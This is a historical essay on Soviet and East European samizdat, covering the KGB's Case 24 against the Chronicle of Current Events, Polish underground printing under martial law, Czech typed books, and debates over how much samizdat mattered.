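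The KGB arrested Gorbanevskaya on 24 December 1969, while she was compiling issue No. 11. Her friends finished it and included a report of her arrest. In 1970 psychiatrists diagnosed her with schizophrenia, and a court sent her to a psychiatric prison-hospital in Kazan. She was released in February 1972. People confined this way had no fixed sentence, and a diagnosis could make their opinions look like symptoms. The Chronicle recorded 164 people whom the authorities declared insane and sent to such hospitals.

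Andropov also told the Politburo that stripping people of their citizenship and exiling them had "proven to be effective", and named Chalidze as an example. Chalidze had lost his citizenship in 1972 while he was on a lecture tour in the United States. Exile gave him access to a printing press, and by the spring of 1973 he was in New York editing *A Chronicle of Human Rights in the USSR*. Time's *The Press Samizdat West* called it one of the most carefully read Russian journals anywhere.

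All these measures required officials to deal with people one at a time, and the Politburo, the country's most powerful committee, sometimes did so itself. Bukovsky Archives' *CPSU and Suppression of Dissent* lists Politburo decisions not to prosecute Vyacheslav Bakhmin and Irina Kaplun in 1970 or an associate of Yakir in 1971. Bakhmin later worked on the Chronicle.

### What a type sample could prove

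The KGB held type samples from office typewriters, so in principle it could match a page to a machine. But a match identified only the machine used for that copy. If a reader in Gorky had retyped the Chronicle, the type led to Gorky and didn't show who had edited it in Moscow. Gorbanevskaya had bought her typewriter on the grey market, so the KGB may never have had a sample from it. Matching type was probably more useful after a search, when officers had both a machine and a page and wanted to prove that the machine's owner had typed the page.

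Handwriting was more dangerous because it could identify the writer. When officers searched Gorbanevskaya's flat in 1969, they missed papers in her desk that could have identified contributors by their handwriting. In the big investigation of 1972 and 1973, the KGB took handwriting specimens from several suspects because so much of its evidence was handwritten. Investigators seem to have learned far more from people than from typewriters. The Chronicle's two long reports on the investigation also mention searches, recorded telephone calls and a great deal of testimony, but no type samples, though the 150-volume case file may well have contained some.

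### The case against the Chronicle

The KGB's investigation of the *Chronicle*, called Case 24, began in January 1972 with searches and arrests in Moscow, Kiev, Vilnius and other cities. According to Time's *Soviet Union Crackdown on Dissent*, the KGB was looking for the editors, their correspondents and the typists who copied each issue.

In June the KGB arrested Yakir, whose father, a Red Army general, had been executed in Stalin's purges. In September it arrested his friend Victor Krasin. In his 1970 report, Andropov had called Yakir the head of the group behind the Chronicle, although the critic Anatoly Yakobson was by then the main editor. Yakir was still a valuable prisoner because he knew so many people. The chain of typists limited what an ordinary reader could give away, but not what someone near the centre could.

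Yakir and Krasin both agreed to testify. According to Meduza's *He betrayed his friends and lived to regret it* (2017), Yakir did so after getting immunity for his pregnant daughter, Irina, and Krasin bargained for the safety of his wife, Nadezhda Yemelkina. On 4 November investigators let Irina visit her father in prison. A Chronicle of Current Events' *Case 24 (part one)* (1972) reports that he told her each new issue of the Chronicle would lengthen his and Krasin's sentences and lead to more arrests. The investigators in the room confirmed the threat of arrests and added that those arrested would not necessarily have worked on the new issue.

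They carried out the threat on 3 January 1973 by arresting Irina Belogorodskaya, an engineer. Her husband said an investigator had linked the arrest to No. 27, even though the KGB knew she had taken no part in it. She refused to testify at first but later named several people, including Ludmila Alekseeva, the typist who would not take money for copying the Chronicle.

The KGB got much of its information by bringing suspects face to face with people who had already talked. D. Markov, from Obninsk, had denied retyping the Chronicle, but admitted it when Yakir repeated the accusation in front of him. Yemelkina, in exile in Siberia, gave no testimony until Krasin spoke to her by telephone. She then told investigators where she had hidden materials in the forest.

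Many others held out. Alekseeva denied what Belogorodskaya had said about her. Tatyana Velikanova, Tatyana Khodorovich and the biologist Sergei Kovalev refused to cooperate at all. One reason they gave, reported in A Chronicle of Current Events' *Case 24 (part two)* (1973), was that no court in the cases they knew of had ever proved samizdat information false, let alone knowingly false.

Investigators had questioned more than 200 people by the time Yakir and Krasin went on trial on 27 August 1973. The charges included copying and circulating the Chronicle, sending documents abroad and taking 4,000 roubles from NTS. The men were also charged with obtaining portable tape recorders from foreigners "for hostile purposes". They pleaded guilty and received three years' imprisonment and three years' exile each. On 5 September they repented before foreign reporters, and Soviet television showed parts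 of the press conference the same day. *The Trial of Yakir and Krasin* (A Chronicle of Current Events, 1973) reports that three weeks later an appeal court cut their prison terms to roughly the time they had already served. Ilya Gabai, a close friend of Yakir who had refused to confirm most of his testimony, killed himself that autumn.

### The return of the Chronicle

The Chronicle's editors stopped publishing after No. 27, dated 15 October 1972. They were prepared to risk their own arrest, but the KGB was threatening to arrest other people for what the editors did. That threat put more pressure on them than locking up typewriters could have.

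By the autumn of 1973 the Chronicle's editors were working again. They explained in A Chronicle of Current Events' *To readers of the "Chronicle"* (1972) that keeping silent would mean helping the KGB's "tactic of hostages". On 7 May 1974 Kovalev, Velikanova and Khodorovich invited foreign journalists to a flat in Moscow and gave them issues 28 to 30, which covered the period when publication had stopped. They also signed a statement taking responsibility for distributing the Chronicle, but did not say they edited it. They hoped that giving their names would make it harder for the KGB to blame somebody else.

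The KGB arrested Kovalev that December, and a court gave him seven years in a camp and three in exile. Khodorovich emigrated under pressure in 1977. Velikanova organised the Chronicle's production until her arrest in November 1979, five and a half years after she announced her involvement to the foreign press. It isn't clear why the KGB waited so long. Alexander Daniel of Memorial lists her sentence as four years in a camp and five in exile (*The editors*, A Chronicle of Current Events), although some accounts give five years in a camp.

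Daniel lists ten people as issue editors between 1968 and 1983. The authorities imprisoned four of them and put Gorbanevskaya in a psychiatric hospital, and two more left the country. Yet the Chronicle published 36 issues after the pause, compared with 27 before it.

Accounts disagree about how many issues of the Chronicle appeared and when it ended, partly because the date on an issue marked the end of the period it covered. Readers might not see the issue until a year later.

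| Issue | Date on the issue | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 April 1968 | By 11 June 1968, when the KGB had a copy |
| 27 | 15 October 1972 | By 13 November 1972, when the KGB seized a copy at Yakir's flat |
| 28 | 31 December 1972 | 7 May 1974 |
| 30 | 31 December 1973 | 7 May 1974 |
| 59 | 15 November 1980 | Never: the KGB seized it on 20 February 1981 |
| 63 | 31 December 1981 | March 1983 |
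| 64 | 30 June 1982 | Summer 1983 |
| 65 | 31 December 1982 | Never: the KGB arrested its editor |

*A Chronicle of Current Events* circulated in 63 issues, Nos. 1 to 64 without No. 59. Its website counts 64 because it includes No. 65, which the editors finished but never circulated. The last issue to circulate, No. 64, has a 1982 cover date but reached readers in 1983.

The Chronicle was most vulnerable before copies of an issue had spread, as the loss of No. 59 shows. Officers searching the flat of Leonid Vul, one of the compilers, took the manuscript and all the materials used to prepare it, according to A Chronicle of Current Events' *The "Chronicle" about itself*. A few weeks later, copies would have been in several cities, and no single search could have destroyed the issue. The editors decided to go straight on to No. 60. Researchers eventually found the text of No. 59 in the KGB's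 files.

On 17 November 1983 the KGB arrested Yuri Shikhanovich, who had edited most issues of the Chronicle since 1980, and nobody replaced him. The KGB had identified the Chronicle's first editor in six weeks but took fifteen years to close it. Case 24 had earlier stopped publication for about a year and a half.

Even then, the KGB did not stop people from collecting and typing this kind of news. Another group in Moscow produced 105 issues of Bulletin V, a typed news sheet that came out faster than the Chronicle, between 1980 and 1983, and a successor called "+" ran from the spring of 1984 to the summer of 1986. In Munich, the former political prisoner Kronid Lyubarsky published a fortnightly bulletin on Soviet human rights from 1978 until 1991.

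### Why the Lithuanian Chronicle survived

The Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania began on 19 March 1972, though some lists give 1971. Priests and nuns modelled it on the Moscow bulletin and mainly reported the persecution of believers. They published 81 issues in seventeen years, and the KGB never managed to shut it down.

Between 1973 and 1983 the KGB arrested two priests, four nuns and eleven lay people for working on the Lithuanian Chronicle. In 1983 it arrested the founder and editor, Father Sigitas Tamkevičius, but another priest, Jonas Boruta, took over. The Moscow Chronicle closed after the KGB arrested Shikhanovich that same year.

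One likely reason is that the Lithuanian editors could draw on the Church. Priests, nuns and active parishioners already knew one another and had other reasons to meet. If the KGB arrested one editor, the others could look for a replacement among them. The Moscow group was a circle of friends and colleagues, and by 1983 many of them were in camps or abroad. A priest with a parish may also have been harder to push into emigration than a scientist who had lost his job.

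Equipment may have helped too. The Lithuanians used simple home-made duplicating machines as well as typewriters, and started each issue with about 100 to 300 copies. The Moscow Chronicle would have had only 258 copies after two rounds of retyping, even if every recipient had done their share. The Lithuanian Chronicle therefore depended on fewer typists, although a duplicator was harder to explain to the police than a typewriter.

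The two bulletins also helped each other. Kovalev and other Moscow dissidents got the Lithuanian Chronicle to the West, and visitors carried it out on photographic film hidden in souvenirs. Lithuanian Americans printed translations, and Vatican Radio and other stations broadcast it to listeners in Lithuania. These routes had been in use for years by the time Shikhanovich was arrested.

The Lithuanians' greatest luck was probably their timing. Boruta took over only about four years before the government began to tolerate independent periodicals. In 1987 Alexander Podrabinek, who had worked on the Moscow Chronicle, returned from exile and started a weekly successor to it without asking permission. The Lithuanian priests and nuns were still publishing then, and they published their last issue on 19 March 1989, seventeen years to the day after the first.

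## Underground printing in Poland, and typed books in Czechoslovakia and Hungary, 1972 to 1989

Home-made duplicators like the Lithuanians' were rare in the Soviet Union, but in Poland such machines became the normal way to publish banned work. From 1976 the Polish opposition printed newspapers and books by the thousand and sold many of them. Poles called this the second circulation (*drugi obieg*), to distinguish it from the official, censored one. Czechoslovakia and Hungary had similar censorship, but underground publishing there stayed much smaller.

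### From ten carbon copies to 3,000 books

In June 1976 Polish workers went on strike over price rises, and the police beat and jailed many of them. That September a group of intellectuals founded the Workers' Defence Committee, or KOR, to help them. KOR's bulletin began as a typescript. One of its editors told SWS, an association of former underground publishers, that their solid old typewriter could make ten copies on thin paper if she hit the keys very hard. She kept one copy and gave nine to people who each made another six to ten. After that the editors lost track of the copies. The first two rounds would have produced between 64 and 100, which was very few for a committee that wanted to reach workers all over Poland.

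According to Doucette's *Books Are Weapons* (2017), two groups of young people, unconnected with each other or with KOR's founders, smuggled duplicators into Poland in 1976. Readers no longer had to retype a text to keep it circulating. The writer Jacek Bocheński called the idea "a revolution in scale within the entire bloc". By 1977 the opposition was printing separate papers for workers and farmers.

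The best-known book publisher was NOWA, the Independent Publishing House, which Mirosław Chojecki and others started in 1977. That autumn it published Tadeusz Konwicki's novel *The Polish Complex*. One buyer, the writer Kazimierz Koźniewski, was a police informer, and Kaczyński (2017) reproduces his reports in *Wolność i Solidarność*. In January 1978 Koźniewski told his handler that NOWA's earlier publications had been barely legible, but that this one was a pleasure to read, with print so clear that it looked like offset. According to Polish History's *A Community in print*, the quality was better because NOWA had secretly used a professional state printing house, which later became a common method.

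Koźniewski put the print run at 3,000. He got the figure from the two men who sold him the book and from general gossip, so it may be too high. Typing 3,000 copies of a 200-page novel, five at a time, would mean typing the book 600 times, which would take about 15,000 hours. Koźniewski paid 200 złotys a copy, and the sellers gladly accepted 300 as a donation. His secret police handler refunded him 1,500 złotys for this and another title.

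None of this was very secret. Writers used their real names, and the hosts of a literary evening in February 1978 posted printed invitations with their address and telephone number. Between 120 and 150 people squeezed into the Warsaw flat and bought several dozen books, with some buying five or six copies of the novel. The police searched activists' homes, detained them for 48 hours at a time and sometimes charged them with ordinary crimes. A contributor to Opinia (2026) was a schoolboy when he first heard of Chojecki, from a Radio Free Europe report that the authorities were accusing Chojecki of stealing a duplicator. In June 1980 a court gave Chojecki a suspended sentence. By then the opposition had published about 150 illegal periodicals, according to Biblioteka Sejmowa (2019), the Polish parliament's library.

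### Four ways to print

NOWA began with a spirit duplicator (Peace Magazine, *The CIA Book Club*, 2026). Typing on a sheet backed with waxy dye left a mirror image of the text on the back. The machine then pressed paper damp with alcohol against this master. The alcohol dissolved a little of the dye onto each copy, so the dye soon ran out.

In the 1980s underground printers mostly used three other methods: the stencil duplicator, screen printing and offset (Polak and Galij-Skarbińska, *Techniki druku w podziemiu w okresie stanu wojennego*). To make a stencil, the typist took the ribbon out of the typewriter so that the keys cut through the coating of a thin sheet. The duplicator then pushed ink through the cuts. Screen printers stretched fine mesh over a wooden frame and coated it with a light-sensitive layer. They shone light through a film of the page, which hardened the layer everywhere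 except where the letters were, then washed out the unhardened parts and pressed ink through the gaps by hand. An offset press carried the page on a thin metal plate, treated so that greasy ink stuck only to the text.

The table gives rough ranges for such equipment in ordinary use. The figures are for one side of a sheet. Underground printers with worn machines and bad paper probably did worse.

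| Method | Copies from one master | Copies per hour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriter and carbon paper | No master | About 40 | A full retyping for every five copies |
| Spirit duplicator | 50 to 200 | 1,000 to 2,000 | Text fades as the dye runs out |
| Stencil duplicator | 1,000 to 3,000 | 1,500 to 3,000 | Needs special stencils and ink |
| Screen-printing frame | Several thousand | 200 to 500 | Slow, and the sheets must dry |
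| Small offset press | 5,000 or more | 3,000 to 6,000 | Heavy, noisy and hard to replace |

The screen was the slowest of the machines but the hardest for the police to control, because a printer could make the frame from wood and cloth and the ink from pigment and ordinary washing paste. The other machines had to come from abroad or from the state. As early as 1969, an opposition group called Movement stole duplicators from government offices. In the 1980s a group in Gdańsk printed its paper on a duplicator stolen from a state electronics plant, according to IPN, the institute that keeps Poland's communist-era police files. Polish offices and factories could not work without the machines that the state wanted to keep from the public, just as Soviet institutes could not work without photocopiers.

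### What martial law seized

Strikes in August 1980 forced the government to accept Solidarity, an independent trade union that soon had nearly ten million members. For sixteen months its branches printed hundreds of bulletins more or less openly. NOWA moved into the Ursus tractor works outside Warsaw, where, according to Peace Magazine, the workforce could protect the printers and presses. The union's Warsaw region, Mazowsze, planned an official weekly with a print run of 250,000.

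On 13 December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski declared martial law and interned thousands of Solidarity's members. Olaszek writes in *Tygodnik Mazowsze* that the police seized most of the union's printing equipment and most of its bulletins closed. The machines were probably easy to find, because after sixteen months of legal work many stood in union offices. Culture.pl's *Drugi Obieg* says that people risked jail for owning a duplicator, and that during martial law they could be severely punished just for owning a typewriter. If so, Poland was for a time stricter about typewriters than the Soviet Union.

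On 16 December 1981, three days after martial law began, a group of women led by Helena Łuczywo and Joanna Szczęsna started typing a news sheet of two or four pages, *Informacja Solidarności*. It came out daily at first, and the editors left bundles at agreed addresses for other underground papers to use. It took two months to find working printing machines. On 11 February 1982 the same group published the first issue of *Tygodnik Mazowsze* ("Mazowsze Weekly"), which printers duplicated in thousands. The editors numbered it 2 in memory of Jerzy Zieleński, the editor of the planned official weekly, who had killed himself on the first day of martial law.

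Olaszek puts the weekly's usual print run at 30,000 to 50,000, with a peak of 80,000 in February 1985. These are the editors' estimates. Nobody knew the exact number because printers in other cities printed extra copies from masters sent from Warsaw. The paper published 290 numbered issues before it closed in April 1989. It was exceptionally large, since most underground periodicals were single-sheet bulletins, many with small print runs. Doucette writes that the number of publications fell steadily between 1982 and 1986. Poland's National Library counts almost 5,500 periodicals and 6,315 books and pamphlets from 1976 to 1989, according to Wierzbicki (2012), in *Tygodnik Mazowsze*. SWS gives about 6,000 periodicals and more than 7,000 books and pamphlets.

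### How to print a secret weekly

Witold Łuczywo, who organised the printing of *Tygodnik Mazowsze*, decided to divide the work among many workshops. His colleagues used one layout to make stencils for duplicators, plates for offset presses and films for screen printing. Couriers left these at drop-off flats, where printing teams collected them. Helena Łuczywo recalled twenty print shops, each with its own team. Copies of the same issue therefore look different, according to a catalogue note on NSZZ "Solidarność" Region Mazowsze's *Tygodnik Mazowsze* (1987).

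An issue usually had four A4 pages. For 50,000 copies, the printers had to print 200,000 pages, which would take one stencil duplicator about 100 hours at 2,000 pages an hour. Twenty shops could do it in five hours each. The printers would also need about 100 stencils, if each lasted 2,000 copies.

Paper was harder to get. Since 1946 the state had controlled the sale of paper and printing supplies. Stanisław Głażewski, who printed the weekly in the town of Puławy, remembered spotting paper in a shop and running home to tell his parents. The whole team then went there, pretended not to know one another and bought one ream each. At two sheets a copy, 50,000 copies used 200 reams, or roughly half a tonne of paper, every week. Shopping like this could supply a local edition but hardly the whole print run. Much of the paper, ink and stencils came hidden in charity shipments from the West. Wierzbicki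 retells a story in which the Church had already given out one load when the printers found that tins marked as baby milk contained printing ink. People from the weekly then went door to door, swapping the tins for real milk.

The printers left distribution to others. In Warsaw, couriers took bundles of the paper to five district flats, each of which received 2,000 to 4,000 copies. Distributors divided these into smaller parcels and passed them on until someone in a factory or institute gave a few copies to trusted colleagues. Books, unlike a two-sheet weekly, needed binding. For 3,000 copies of a 200-page novel, people had to put 300,000 leaves in order, which took space and several workers. Doucette notes that publishers printed and collated away from their own homes because the police regularly searched the homes of known opponents.

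Separating the jobs limited what any one person could tell the police. Even some of the editors' close colleagues did not know that the same women produced both the weekly and *Informacja Solidarności*. When Łuczywo and Szczęsna realised that only they knew the whole network, they had a friend, Elżbieta Regulska, memorise it in case the police arrested them both. At the end, Regulska asked how they kept in touch with *Informacja Solidarności*, because they had forgotten to tell her that they wrote it.

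The separation was never complete. Paweł Bąkowski, who set up the distribution, also ran the NOWA print shop in Falenica, on the outskirts of Warsaw, that produced the first issues. He later said that the team left several traces every week, each leading to the print shop. The police found it in August 1982 and arrested one of the printers. Bąkowski went into hiding for a year, then left Poland. In early spring 1983 the police found a distribution centre, which stopped the weekly for three weeks. They also forged an issue containing an invented interview with Solidarity's Warsaw leader.

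In 1985 the police caught two of the weekly's twenty print shops, and its print run fell from 80,000 to 50,000. If all the shops had been the same size, the run would have fallen by only a tenth, so those two must have been unusually large, or other printers cut back because they were afraid. The police did not catch the editors together until October 1988, when they took money, computers and the paper's archive, but the weekly continued to publish.

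Helena Łuczywo estimated that the editors spent 80 per cent of their energy on avoiding the police and keeping the system running, and only 20 per cent on the paper itself. By 1987 each issue passed through 37 flats. Tomasz Chlebowski, who built the paper's information network, thought that 10,000 to 20,000 people might have helped to distribute it. His estimate seems plausible, since a print run of 70,000 works out at only three and a half to seven copies per person.

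In 1987 the editors spent 700,000 to 750,000 złotys a month but earned only 350,000 to 400,000 from sales. Gifts from readers and money from abroad covered the difference. *Kultura*, an émigré monthly in Paris, sent 1,000 dollars a month, which at black-market rates could have filled the gap by itself. Jaworski records that Swedish supporters paid for a Solidarity office in Stockholm. The CIA also supplied printing equipment to the Polish underground, in an operation separate from its book programme. But outside money did not reach everyone equally. One of the weekly's printing managers complained in 1987 that Solidarity's regional leaders had given his team only one worn-out offset press.

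### The lorry at Świnoujście

On 23 March 1984, customs officers at Świnoujście, on Poland's Baltic coast, found dozens of books hidden in a Mercedes lorry that had arrived on the ferry *Wilanów* from Copenhagen with donated clothes and medicine. According to *The book smugglers who helped topple the Soviet empire* (English, 2025), the driver, a young French tax official named Jacky Challot, handed out dollars, chocolate and Marlboro cigarettes, as he usually did at this border. The officers were about to wave him through when a senior colleague noticed that the lorry seemed shorter inside than out. Specialists broke through the front wall of the cargo bay, and the books fell out of a hidden compartment.

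The books were only part of the load. IPN's catalogue entry for Challot's prison file, *Akta osobowe tymczasowo aresztowanego dot. Challot Jacky Jean Etienne*, lists the charge as smuggling "printing materials and other items". He stayed in custody until 3 July, a little over three months.

A charity lorry was good cover because Poland badly needed the aid and customs officers had little reason to take every vehicle apart. Bribes also helped with officers who would take them. The compartment failed because anyone could detect it with a tape measure. Officers probably looked harder at other lorries afterwards, so the smugglers may have lost a hiding place as well as a load. The smugglers in Lund lost their large load at Gdańsk because of an informer instead. According to Sowiński, he had won their trust with a letter of recommendation from the Polish underground.

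The seizure at Świnoujście did no lasting harm to *Tygodnik Mazowsze*, which reached its highest print run eleven months later. Losing a press or a tonne of paper mattered more than losing a parcel of books, because printers could have used the press or paper to make thousands of copies. But supplies came by several routes, and stopping a lorry at the border did not lead the police to the print shops.

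### Typed books in Prague, stencils in Budapest

After the Soviet-led invasion of 1968, Czechoslovakia's new leaders banned hundreds of writers, including the novelist Ludvík Vaculík, who had written the most famous manifesto of that year's reforms. In 1972 he started Padlock Editions (*Edice Petlice*), a series of typed books by banned authors. Typists made about a dozen copies at a time. The author signed each one, often beneath a notice forbidding further copying.

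The signature and the notice were partly a legal defence. Authors could say they were lending a manuscript to friends, not publishing a book. The signature also showed that the author approved the text, an assurance most Soviet typescripts lacked. Readers often ignored the notice and made more copies. Václav Havel, the playwright and later president, started a similar series, *Expedice*, in 1975.

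Padlock Editions had published nearly 400 titles by the end of communist rule. At a dozen copies each, that is fewer than 5,000 volumes, less than twice NOWA's reported print run for one Konwicki novel. Retyping raised the number of copies, and émigré presses printed many of the books abroad. Catholic groups in Moravia and Slovakia used duplicators instead of typewriters to produce religious texts, and some of their members went to prison for it.

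Hungary fell somewhere between Poland and Czechoslovakia. In the 1970s its dissidents passed round typescripts, and in 1974 a court gave the writer Miklós Haraszti a suspended sentence over copies of his book about piecework in a tractor factory. In 1981 Gábor Demszky went to Poland to learn how the underground printed, and came back to found AB Independent Publishers. Hungarian dissidents soon began to draw on Polish printing methods, according to Biblioteka Sejmowa. The political journal *Beszélő* first appeared in December 1981, printed from stencils in about 1,000 copies. László Rajk, an architect, sold underground publications from his flat in central Budapest until the authorities forced him out in 1983. The police mostly searched homes, confiscated machines and imposed fines. They also beat Demszky at a traffic stop in 1983, and a court then gave him a suspended sentence for assaulting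 them.

### Why Poland printed so much more

Equipment limited the size of each print run, and KOR could not have gone from ten copies to 3,000 by typing. But a lack of machines was probably not the main reason Czechs and Hungarians printed less than Poles. Czechoslovak offices had duplicators too, and anyone with wood, cloth and a lamp could build a printing frame, yet few Czechs used either. The Hungarians learned the Polish methods in 1981 and still printed far fewer copies. The Poles lost most of their machines after martial law was imposed, but they were printing thousands of copies again within two months.

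Police pressure explains more of the Czechoslovak case. In 1979 a Prague court sentenced Havel to four and a half years in prison for his work with a committee that defended political prisoners. A Polish publisher at that time was more likely to spend 48 hours in a cell. Signed typescripts made sense under such pressure because a typist needed no accomplices and could claim to be copying a friend's manuscript. Sowiński's *Wojna na znużenie* gives the police's limited strategy as one reason NOWA survived the 1980s, along with stubborn activists and support from émigrés. But Hungary's police were also fairly mild, and its underground press stayed small, while Poland's largest underground newspaper started during the harshest months of martial law.

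The third explanation is that Polish publishers had far more supporters. Solidarity had members in almost every large workplace, including state printing plants. The Catholic Church had kept some independence, and a student group at its university in Lublin was among the first to print on a machine from the West. Many older Poles also remembered the underground press of the Second World War, whose main newspaper had a print run of 44,000 in 1944. Printing needed this support more than typing did, because it relied on dozens of households to lend their flats, buy paper, carry parcels and keep quiet.

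But Solidarity cannot explain how the printing started, because it did not exist until 1980. Doucette estimates that the underground press had thousands of readers in the 1970s, and argues that the press itself helped turn scattered opponents into a movement. Public sympathy is not enough to explain it either. Many Czechs had supported the reforms of 1968, but few were willing to risk prison by keeping a duplicator at home. Most likely, mild policing in the late 1970s let a few Poles start printing, and by December 1981 too many people were involved for the police to stop it by taking the machines.

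## How many people it reached and whether it mattered, 1985 to 1991

Estimates of how many people read Soviet samizdat differ by a factor of ten or more, because nobody could count the typed copies. A typist in Moscow did not know how many people in other cities were retyping the same pages. Polish underground editors, by contrast, could estimate their readership from print runs.

In 2001, Valeria Stelmakh, a Russian sociologist of reading, gave one of the lowest estimates, an average of about 200,000 readers. Von Zitzewitz, in her chapter for Rebecchini and Vassena, reports estimates from hundreds of thousands to several million, and thinks a reliable figure is impossible. The range covers everyone involved, including people who only read, and she stresses that the number varied widely from decade to decade.

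Both could be right if Stelmakh's average means the number of people reading samizdat at any one time. A student who once borrowed *Doctor Zhivago* for a night belongs in von Zitzewitz's count but would barely change that average. Suppose 200,000 people were reading samizdat at any time over thirty years, and each read it for five years before emigrating, losing interest or losing touch with the friend who supplied it. The total would be 1.2 million people.

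A readership of 200,000 would be one person in 1,300 in a country of about 265 million. But most readers were probably well educated, like those who answered von Zitzewitz's survey. The Soviet Union had roughly 15 million graduates in 1979, so if all the readers had been graduates, about one graduate in 75 would have read samizdat. At that rate, a research institute with 500 graduates would have had six or seven readers, and one in central Moscow would probably have had several times as many. Von Zitzewitz puts the number of active dissidents in the hundreds, so the great majority of readers never signed a protest letter or joined a demonstration.

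### What one legal edition could do

In November 1962 *Novyi Mir* published *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich*, Solzhenitsyn's short novel about a labour camp, after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev personally approved it. The Solzhenitsyn Center gives the magazine's circulation as a little over 100,000. A listing on the auction site Catawiki gives 96,900 copies, plus 25,000 that the Party allowed afterwards. In 1963 the cheap fiction series *Roman-Gazeta* printed another 700,000, and a Moscow publisher issued about 100,000 as a book. That makes roughly 900,000 to 920,000 legal copies in less than a year.

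If the novel filled 130 typed pages, a typist making five copies at a time would have needed nearly 1,500 years of full-time work to produce 900,000 copies. If four people read each printed copy, the novel had 3.6 million readers, which is within the range of estimates of how many people ever had anything to do with samizdat.

Readers could also write to the author. Solzhenitsyn received hundreds of letters, some addressed only to "Ryazan", the city where he lived. Many came from former prisoners, and he used their stories in *The Gulag Archipelago*. An author whose work circulated only in typescript could not expect so many letters, because strangers had no safe way to find out where to write.

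After Khrushchev fell in 1964, the authorities tried to take the novel out of circulation. Libraries withdrew it on secret instructions from the second half of the 1960s, and in January 1974 Glavlit banned everything by Solzhenitsyn that had appeared in the Soviet Union. According to the newspaper Dawn, copies of the book were destroyed and the story was torn out of magazines. Librarians could remove their own copies, but a great many others were in people's homes. Soviet censorship worked best before publication, because officials could not get all the copies back once the state's own presses had printed a text in these numbers.

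### What Radio Liberty's archive contained

The largest count of samizdat texts comes from the collection that Radio Liberty built in Munich. Joo (2004), in *Voices of freedom*, classed about 62 per cent of the collection's 6,607 items as political, 20 per cent as religious and 17 per cent as nationalist. Only 73 items, or about 1 per cent, were literary.

That last figure is a poor measure of what people read. Komaromi (2012) points out in *Samizdat and Soviet Dissident Publics* that Radio Liberty left literary works out of its catalogue, along with texts that were due to appear elsewhere. The station wanted documents that it could broadcast and that researchers could use to study Soviet affairs. Its archive therefore lacks most of the poems and novels that typists copied. The figure also counts a one-page appeal and a long treatise as one item each, and it does not show how many copies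 of either existed.

The archive is a better guide to what political samizdat contained. Most of the political items were personal statements, appeals, protests, and reports of arrests and trials, much like the *Chronicle of Current Events*. Crimean Tatars, Volga Germans and Meskhetian Turks, whom Stalin had deported, demanded to go home. Orthodox, Catholic, Baptist, Pentecostal and Adventist believers wrote most of the religious texts. There were three Buddhist texts and no known Islamic ones, although the Soviet Union had tens of millions of Muslims. Muslims may have written texts that never reached Munich, or relied more on teaching by word of mouth.

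Joo divides the samizdat writers who proposed political programmes into socialists, democrats and Slavophiles. The socialists wanted the state to live up to its own Marxist ideals, and lost much of their hope when Soviet tanks ended the Czechoslovak reforms of 1968. The democrats wanted a different political system but mostly favoured gradual, open methods. The Slavophiles rejected both socialism and democracy as Western imports and looked to Russian tradition and the Orthodox Church, and some were openly antisemitic. The three groups agreed on little except that they should be able to publish. Anyone who argues that samizdat brought about a particular political result therefore has to explain which of these programmes it advanced.

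### How the controls ended

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and began to loosen censorship the following year, under the slogan *glasnost*, or openness. In December 1986 he let the physicist Andrei Sakharov return to Moscow from Gorky, the closed city where the authorities had confined him since 1980. Early in 1987 the authorities began to release other political prisoners.

From that spring, people started new typed and duplicated periodicals and met little resistance. Sergei Grigoryants, a former prisoner, edited one called *Glasnost*. The Democratic Union, which called itself an opposition party, published *Svobodnoye slovo* ("Free Word") from 1988. Within a year or two, more than 200 unofficial titles were circulating. Archivists usually call these the "alternative press" to distinguish them from the samizdat of earlier decades. Komaromi has catalogued about 300 samizdat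 periodicals from 1956 to 1986.

Official magazines then began to print the banned classics. In 1987 two of them published Akhmatova's *Requiem*, about 25 years after *Novyi Mir* had turned it down. *Novyi Mir* serialised *Doctor Zhivago* in 1988 and printed long extracts from *The Gulag Archipelago* in the second half of 1989. By then the magazine was selling more than 1.5 million copies a month.

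The law changed more slowly. In 1989 the government narrowed Article 70 to calls for the violent overthrow of the system and dropped Article 190-1, the slander law. The Politburo did not agree to let ordinary citizens use copying machines until November of that year. For a few months before then, Soviet citizens could buy a magazine containing *The Gulag Archipelago* but needed official permission to photocopy a page of it. The press law of June 1990 abolished censorship and allowed citizens to found newspapers, provided they registered them. Glavlit, by then renamed and with little left to do, closed in 1991.

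In Czechoslovakia the change took weeks. *The “Old” Samizdat Is Dead, Long Live the “New” Samizdat!* quotes Havel's farewell in the last underground issue of the newspaper *Lidové noviny*, from December 1989: "Hello printer, hello new readers, hello freedom!" A few months later a group calling itself the Liberated Samizdat Club promised to go back to self-publishing, this time legally, with books that had never appeared in print.

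### The case that samizdat hardly mattered

In *Uncivil Society*, their 2009 book about the revolutions of 1989, Kotkin and Gross dismiss the idea that dissidents brought down communism in Eastern Europe. Many writers had described the opposition as a "civil society", a network of independent groups strong enough to stand up to the state. Kotkin and Gross call this "claptrap". In most countries, they write, the opposition consisted of a few hundred people, sometimes a few dozen, with "a handful of harassed illegal associations" and some samizdat. They faced hundreds of thousands of officials, officers and policemen, who controlled the buildings, the money and the telephones.

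Their own explanation is that the communist establishments ruined themselves. Governments borrowed from the West to buy consumer goods, could not repay the loans and borrowed more. They promoted obedient people over able ones and punished anyone who reported bad news. Then Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue them. Some governments negotiated, while others held out until huge crowds formed, like depositors rushing to a bank they suspect is failing. A passage from the book, reproduced in Far Outliers' *1989* (2023), calls civil society "more a consequence than a primary cause of 1989".

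Kotkin and Gross's best evidence is how little organisation the crowds had. At the start of 1989 the Czechoslovak security service estimated that the country had at most 500 active dissidents, with a core of about 60. On 19 November some 200,000 people gathered in the centre of Prague, and eight days later about a million took part in a general strike. East Germany and Romania also had enormous protests and hardly any organised opposition. Kotkin and Gross go too far in saying that dissidents led none of this in Prague. Havel and his friends founded Civic Forum on 19 November and negotiated the government's surrender, and Havel was president within six weeks. But the dissidents did not bring most of those people onto the streets, and the strike cannot be explained by samizdat novels that circulated in a dozen typed copies.

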